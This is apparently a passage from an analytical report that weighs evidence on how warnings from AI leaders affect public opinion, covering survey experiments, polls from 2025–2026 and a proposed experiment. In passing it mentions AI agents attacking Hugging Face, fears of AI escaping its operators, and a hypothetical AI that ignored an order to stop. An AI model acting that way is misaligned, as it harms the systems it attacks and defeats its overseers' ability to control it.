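The largest experiments on this subject address the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) questioned 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

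Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups.

The existential headlines modestly raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people raising their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs.

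"Capability" is awkward to measure, though. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so someone who thought AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly wouldn't might still have given a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem, and in later studies they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The effect they found consistently was on capability.

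The headlines about extinction did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. The best evidence that they distract people from those harms came from the second study, in which readers of the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false positives by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In the larger third study, the difference was small and ran in the opposite direction.

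The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as support for the broader view that worrying about one danger from AI tends to go with worrying about others. Consistent with this, the existential headlines in the first study also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. But the effect was weaker in the third study and wasn't statistically significant after the correction, so the evidence that existential warnings don't distract from present harms is stronger than the evidence that one worry increases another.

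These experiments can't settle every version of the complaint. Many critics worry less about what ordinary readers believe than about how legislators, journalists and charities spend their time and money. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

The results also show only the effect of *additional* warnings. By February 2024, many participants, including those in the control group, had presumably heard of the 2023 statement on extinction. If that statement had already alarmed everyone it was going to, five more headlines would have had little effect, even if the original warning had a large one. On the other hand, participants read all five at once and answered questions soon afterwards, so the effect might have faded within days.

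### Does it matter whether AI "thinks"?

AI leaders and journalists often write as if AI had a mind, and critics say that this frightens or misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers excluded those who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 people.

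Four of the five reading packets neutrally explained either language models or recommendation systems, each in two versions with the same facts. One version of the language model packet said that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them".

The choice of words made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

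This seems to conflict with the experiments of Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, in which AI seemed more threatening when a description called it autonomous. But calling an AI autonomous is a claim about what it can do, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed only the style. A leader who says that an AI "wants" to finish a task may therefore alarm people less than one who says, in neutral language, that it ignored an order to stop. Hou and colleagues also tested people in only one sitting, and people who read every day for years that AI "thinks" might respond differently.

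The fifth packet, which was meant to be frightening, contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 people who read it came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

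Of the two clear results, the one about society is more trustworthy. People answered the same question about society before and after the reading, so a change in their answers probably shows a change of mind. The questions about safety testing differed between the two surveys, and everyone received them in the same order. If the later questions were about things that testing can't easily prevent, confidence in testing would have fallen even if the reading had no effect.

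A control group would have revealed this, because its confidence would have fallen too. The readers of the neutral packets answered the same questions and could have been that group, but the published test used only the before-and-after changes of the 97. The test of the questions about losing control also lacked a comparison group. With so few readers as well, its inconclusive result doesn't show that warnings leave people's views on control unchanged.

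### Persuading people and moving them to act

A warning can convince people without getting them to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

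Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked fifth or sixth of the six themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Like other forced choices, this test produces only a ranking. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages would have persuaded everyone to sign a petition. Nobody in the test was observed signing anything. With three messages per theme, one poor message can distort a theme's average. In the mental-health theme, a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real" pulled down the score.

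Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. The test didn't measure whether any of these was the cause. The result also supports the paper's recommended strategy of campaigning on jobs and relationships. Still, it is plausible that a truck driver finds it easier to write to his senator about self-driving trucks than about extinction.

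The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. At the time, a campaigner who warned of AI escaping its operators had no famous example to point to. If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, the attack may have reduced it, and the same 18 messages might rank differently now.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the largest change of opinion but has the weakest design. The event was a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

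About 180 people attended, and the organisers could match the before and after answers of 89. Of those 89, 29 raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, six lowered it, and 54 gave the same answer both times. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, so when the median moved up one range, it rose by 20 points, from 50% to 70%.

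The audience chose to attend, which limits what can be learned from these figures about anyone else. A random group of Americans might have shifted less, since people who choose to hear that AI will kill everyone may be unusually open to the argument. It might also have shifted more, since the audience may have arrived with little room to become more worried. The 89 people in the matched group were self-selected a second time, because another 40 answered the first survey but couldn't be matched to the second. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was about 4.4 points rather than 6.4 (6.4 × 89 ÷ 129 ≈ 4.4).

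The study also had no control group. Some attendees might have given a higher number the second time because they had thought about the question for longer, or because they felt they should after a speaker had spent an hour trying to convince them. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper, so the speaker helped evaluate the effect of his own talk.

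The organisers of a popular event could easily create a control group. If 360 people want 180 seats, the organisers can draw lots and survey everyone before and after the event. Winners and losers would be equally interested in the subject, so a larger rise in concern among the winners would be due to the event. The result would apply only to people who wanted to attend.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The groups had started with similar estimates. This pattern needs a better test, but if newcomers in general are the easiest to persuade, each new warning should have less effect than the last as the public becomes familiar with the argument.

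### Did opinion change in 2026?

Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, but much of the change came too early for the leaders' calls for a slowdown to have caused it. The Quinnipiac University Poll has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. In late September, after the summer's incidents and Amodei's essay, it was two points lower than in March.

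According to Fortune (2026), an NBC News poll in early March had already found that 46% of registered voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. Only Iran and the Democratic Party did worse in that poll.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports surveys with Bentley University in which 40% of Americans said in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. This fell to 31% in 2025, then returned to about its earlier level, 39%, in 2026. Warnings about AI continued between 2023 and 2025, so if they raise concern, something else was reducing it faster.

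The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys ended on 19 July, before the leaders' September calls, so they are a baseline and can't show the calls' effect. The share of all respondents expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% in February–March to 39% in June–July, a change small enough to be due to chance. Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, the share changed by −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.1 to +2.3. This estimate is more precise because following the same people removes chance differences between the samples.

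Reuters and Ipsos conducted the poll closest to those calls, questioning 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking the question in March.

A rise of three points between two polls of this size is within sampling error. The Reuters/Ipsos polls that Ipsos (2026) ran in May and that Ipsos ran in June had 1,271 and 1,262 respondents, and each had a margin of ±2.8 points. If the August and September polls had similar margins, the margin on the change between them would be:

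√(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ ±4.0 percentage points.

The true change could therefore be anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. A record high is also weaker evidence of a rise than it sounds, because even if opinion had not changed, the latest of seven Reuters polls would be the highest about one time in seven.

| Pollster | Answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
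| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |

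*The answers are paraphrases. Shares are comparable within a row but not between rows.*

Answers to another long-running question have hardly changed either. In August 2024, 51% of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives 52% for a recent Pew survey. He compares five differently worded surveys and finds that negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them.

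None of these trends measures beliefs about losing control of AI. Someone who already thought AI was bad for society because of fake videos could have begun to fear rogue agents in July without changing her answer to any of the four questions in the table. YouGov reported from a poll on 18–21 September that concerns about AI were "rising quickly", so some worries may have grown while these measures stayed flat. A pollster would have needed to ask an identically worded question about control before and after the summer to track those beliefs.

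### Hearing a warning and agreeing with it

The leaders' calls for a slowdown reached most of the public. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. In the same poll, 55% said slowing down would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

The two figures don't show whether the companies' calls persuaded people. We can infer only that at least 24% of respondents both followed the news and favoured slowing down (69 + 55 − 100). Even if nearly everyone who favoured slowing down had followed the news, they might have followed it because they were already worried.

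The public also seems to have wanted slower development before most company leaders did. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey found 51% support for a pause on some AI research, with 25% opposed, when most heads of AI companies weren't asking for one. A pause is a stronger demand than a slowdown, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that in September 2026 the leaders were moving towards a position that about half the public already held. The leaders' calls may have done more to weaken opposition than to win support, though the different wording could also explain that.

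### Too many causes at once

Several other things could have made Americans more worried about AI in 2026, and most of them were in the news at the same time as the leaders' warnings.

**AI incidents** are the most obvious alternative explanation for the public's beliefs. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Neri and Cozman argued in 2019 that experts' public statements strongly influence how people see AI's risks, and that awareness of existential risk may owe more to those statements than to actual incidents. That was reasonable before the attack on Hugging Face, when there were few incidents to learn from. Hacking topped the list of dangers in the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, which is consistent with people reacting to the attack itself. But nobody published results for the same question before July, so hacking may already have ranked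 first.

News stories that carried the leaders' warnings also covered resignations and warnings from staff. In September a researcher left Anthropic and said publicly that AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. A reader who became alarmed that month might have been responding to the researcher's resignation rather than to the chief executive's warnings.

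Worry about **jobs** fits the timing of the earlier rise better than the incidents do. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting harm in their daily lives rose by 11 points, and the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete*. In June, shortly after a wave of AI-related job cuts at large companies, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% feared someone in their household would lose a job to AI.

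People's trust in what AI tells them hardly changed over the same period. The share who thought they could trust AI-generated information all or most of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Growing disappointment with AI's accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

Trippenbach and colleagues note that statements by AI leaders helped make jobs a prominent subject. Leaders may therefore have added to the fear of unemployment, and some of the rise before March could be an effect of their warnings, though those warnings were about jobs rather than control.

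Data centres have turned people against AI for local reasons. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose sharply, while views on AI's impact and regulation hardly changed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October data centres had a prominent role in major races before the midterm elections. Someone who hears a data centre's cooling fans at night may tell a pollster that AI is bad for society without having any view about superintelligence.

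**Media coverage** brings all of these causes, including the leaders' warnings, to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement and other prominent warnings, then increased in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Searches show curiosity rather than belief, but stories about individual victims seem to have raised public interest in regulation when open letters had not.

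**Politicians** may also have made the public more or less worried. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have reassured some Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact, a gap of five points. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, a gap of 16 points, The Pulse of NH reports. The parties may have moved apart after Trump spoke, but the October poll offered no neutral answer, and making undecided people choose could have widened the gap by itself.

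Comparing dates can't separate these causes, partly because some of them caused others. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, helped to prompt Amodei's essay. If the attack also frightened the public, concern would have risen around the time of his warning even if nobody had read the essay. Leaders may also have spoken out because the public, Congress or their own staff were already worried.

A better-timed survey would help a little. When an event happens during a survey, pollsters can sometimes estimate its effect by comparing people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Annenberg's summer survey could have allowed this by accident, since it questioned one part of its sample in June and the other in July. But the method works only if nothing else important happens at the same time. In September 2026, a pollster would have had to separate the effect of Amodei's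 essay from the effects of a resignation at his company, a cancelled release at OpenAI and an election campaign.

### Distrusted speakers

Most Americans do not trust the people giving the warnings. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% did not trust the leaders of AI companies at all, 29% trusted them "not so much", and only 3% trusted them a lot.

People are suspicious of the companies' motives too. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in mid-May whether AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to achieve each of four aims. 78% said yes to giving themselves more power, 78% to replacing human workers, 71% to making scientific and medical advances, and 68% to making tasks easier. At least 49% must have said yes to both power and scientific advances (78 + 71 − 100), so many people who think the companies want power don't see them as purely selfish. The yes-or-no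 format may have inflated all four figures.

Opinion was more evenly split in a survey a year earlier of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. That survey asked about developers' intentions and included four European countries, so the difference doesn't show that trust has fallen since.

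Many people distrust the leaders but share their fears. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, so at least 47% must have been in both groups (73 + 74 − 100). These people may have formed their view independently, or they may have believed the warnings despite distrusting the leaders.

The second possibility is less odd than it sounds. A buyer learns little when a car dealer praises a car, because he would praise it anyway. But if he says the brakes are bad, she is likely to believe him, even if she thinks he is a crook, because saying so could lose him the sale.

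The same reasoning applies to a warning about AI, and the effect depends on what the listener thinks the speaker gains. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. She assumes that alarming talk is bad for business, so that a chief executive would give a public warning 60% of the time if AI were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. After hearing such a warning, she should put the chance of danger at about 56%:

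(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

Now suppose she trusts his character just as much but thinks warnings attract investors and win companies influence over the rules, so he would give one 60% of the time either way. The warning then carries no information, and her estimate should stay at 30%.

Critics who say AI companies profit from fear could therefore weaken a warning without disputing anything in it. It is hard to tell which of the two listeners is more typical. The 78% who told CBS the companies want more power might see a call for regulation as another attempt to get it. But CBS asked about companies encouraging people to *use* AI, and a leader who calls for a slowdown seems to be doing the opposite.

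A few people seem to have taken the leaders' worry as an admission. In open-ended answers to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), conducted in the spring, some respondents remarked without prompting that even AI's builders didn't seem to feel in control. Most respondents had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. They may hear a warning from Anthropic and a reassurance from Meta as both coming from "the AI companies".

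Leaders can also influence people who wouldn't listen to them directly. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s onwards which found that voters were influenced mainly by well-informed people in their own communities and less by the mass media. A man who distrusts Amodei may hear Amodei's argument from his sister, who read the essay, and accept it because it comes from her.

### The missing experiment

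Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, and Hou and colleagues varied the style of the text. No published experiment seems to give people the same warning from different speakers, which would be needed to test whether the leaders' position makes their words more or less persuasive.

Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign participants to five groups. Four would read the same paragraph about losing control of AI, attributed to the head of an AI company, a researcher who has resigned from one, a university scientist or nobody. The fifth would read about something else. Participants would then estimate the chance that people will lose control of AI and say what they thought the speaker stood to gain. Researchers could also tell half of the group reading the company head's warning that a slowdown would cost the company billions, to test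 whether an apparent sacrifice makes the warning more convincing.

The study would need to be fairly large, because the differences between speakers are probably small. Suppose that about half of each group ends up thinking a loss of control is likely, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Each group would need:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people.

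Five groups would take about 7,850 participants, fewer than the 10,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's three studies. Splitting the first group in two without losing precision would raise the total to about 9,400. Surveying the same people again a month later would show whether any effect of the warning lasted.
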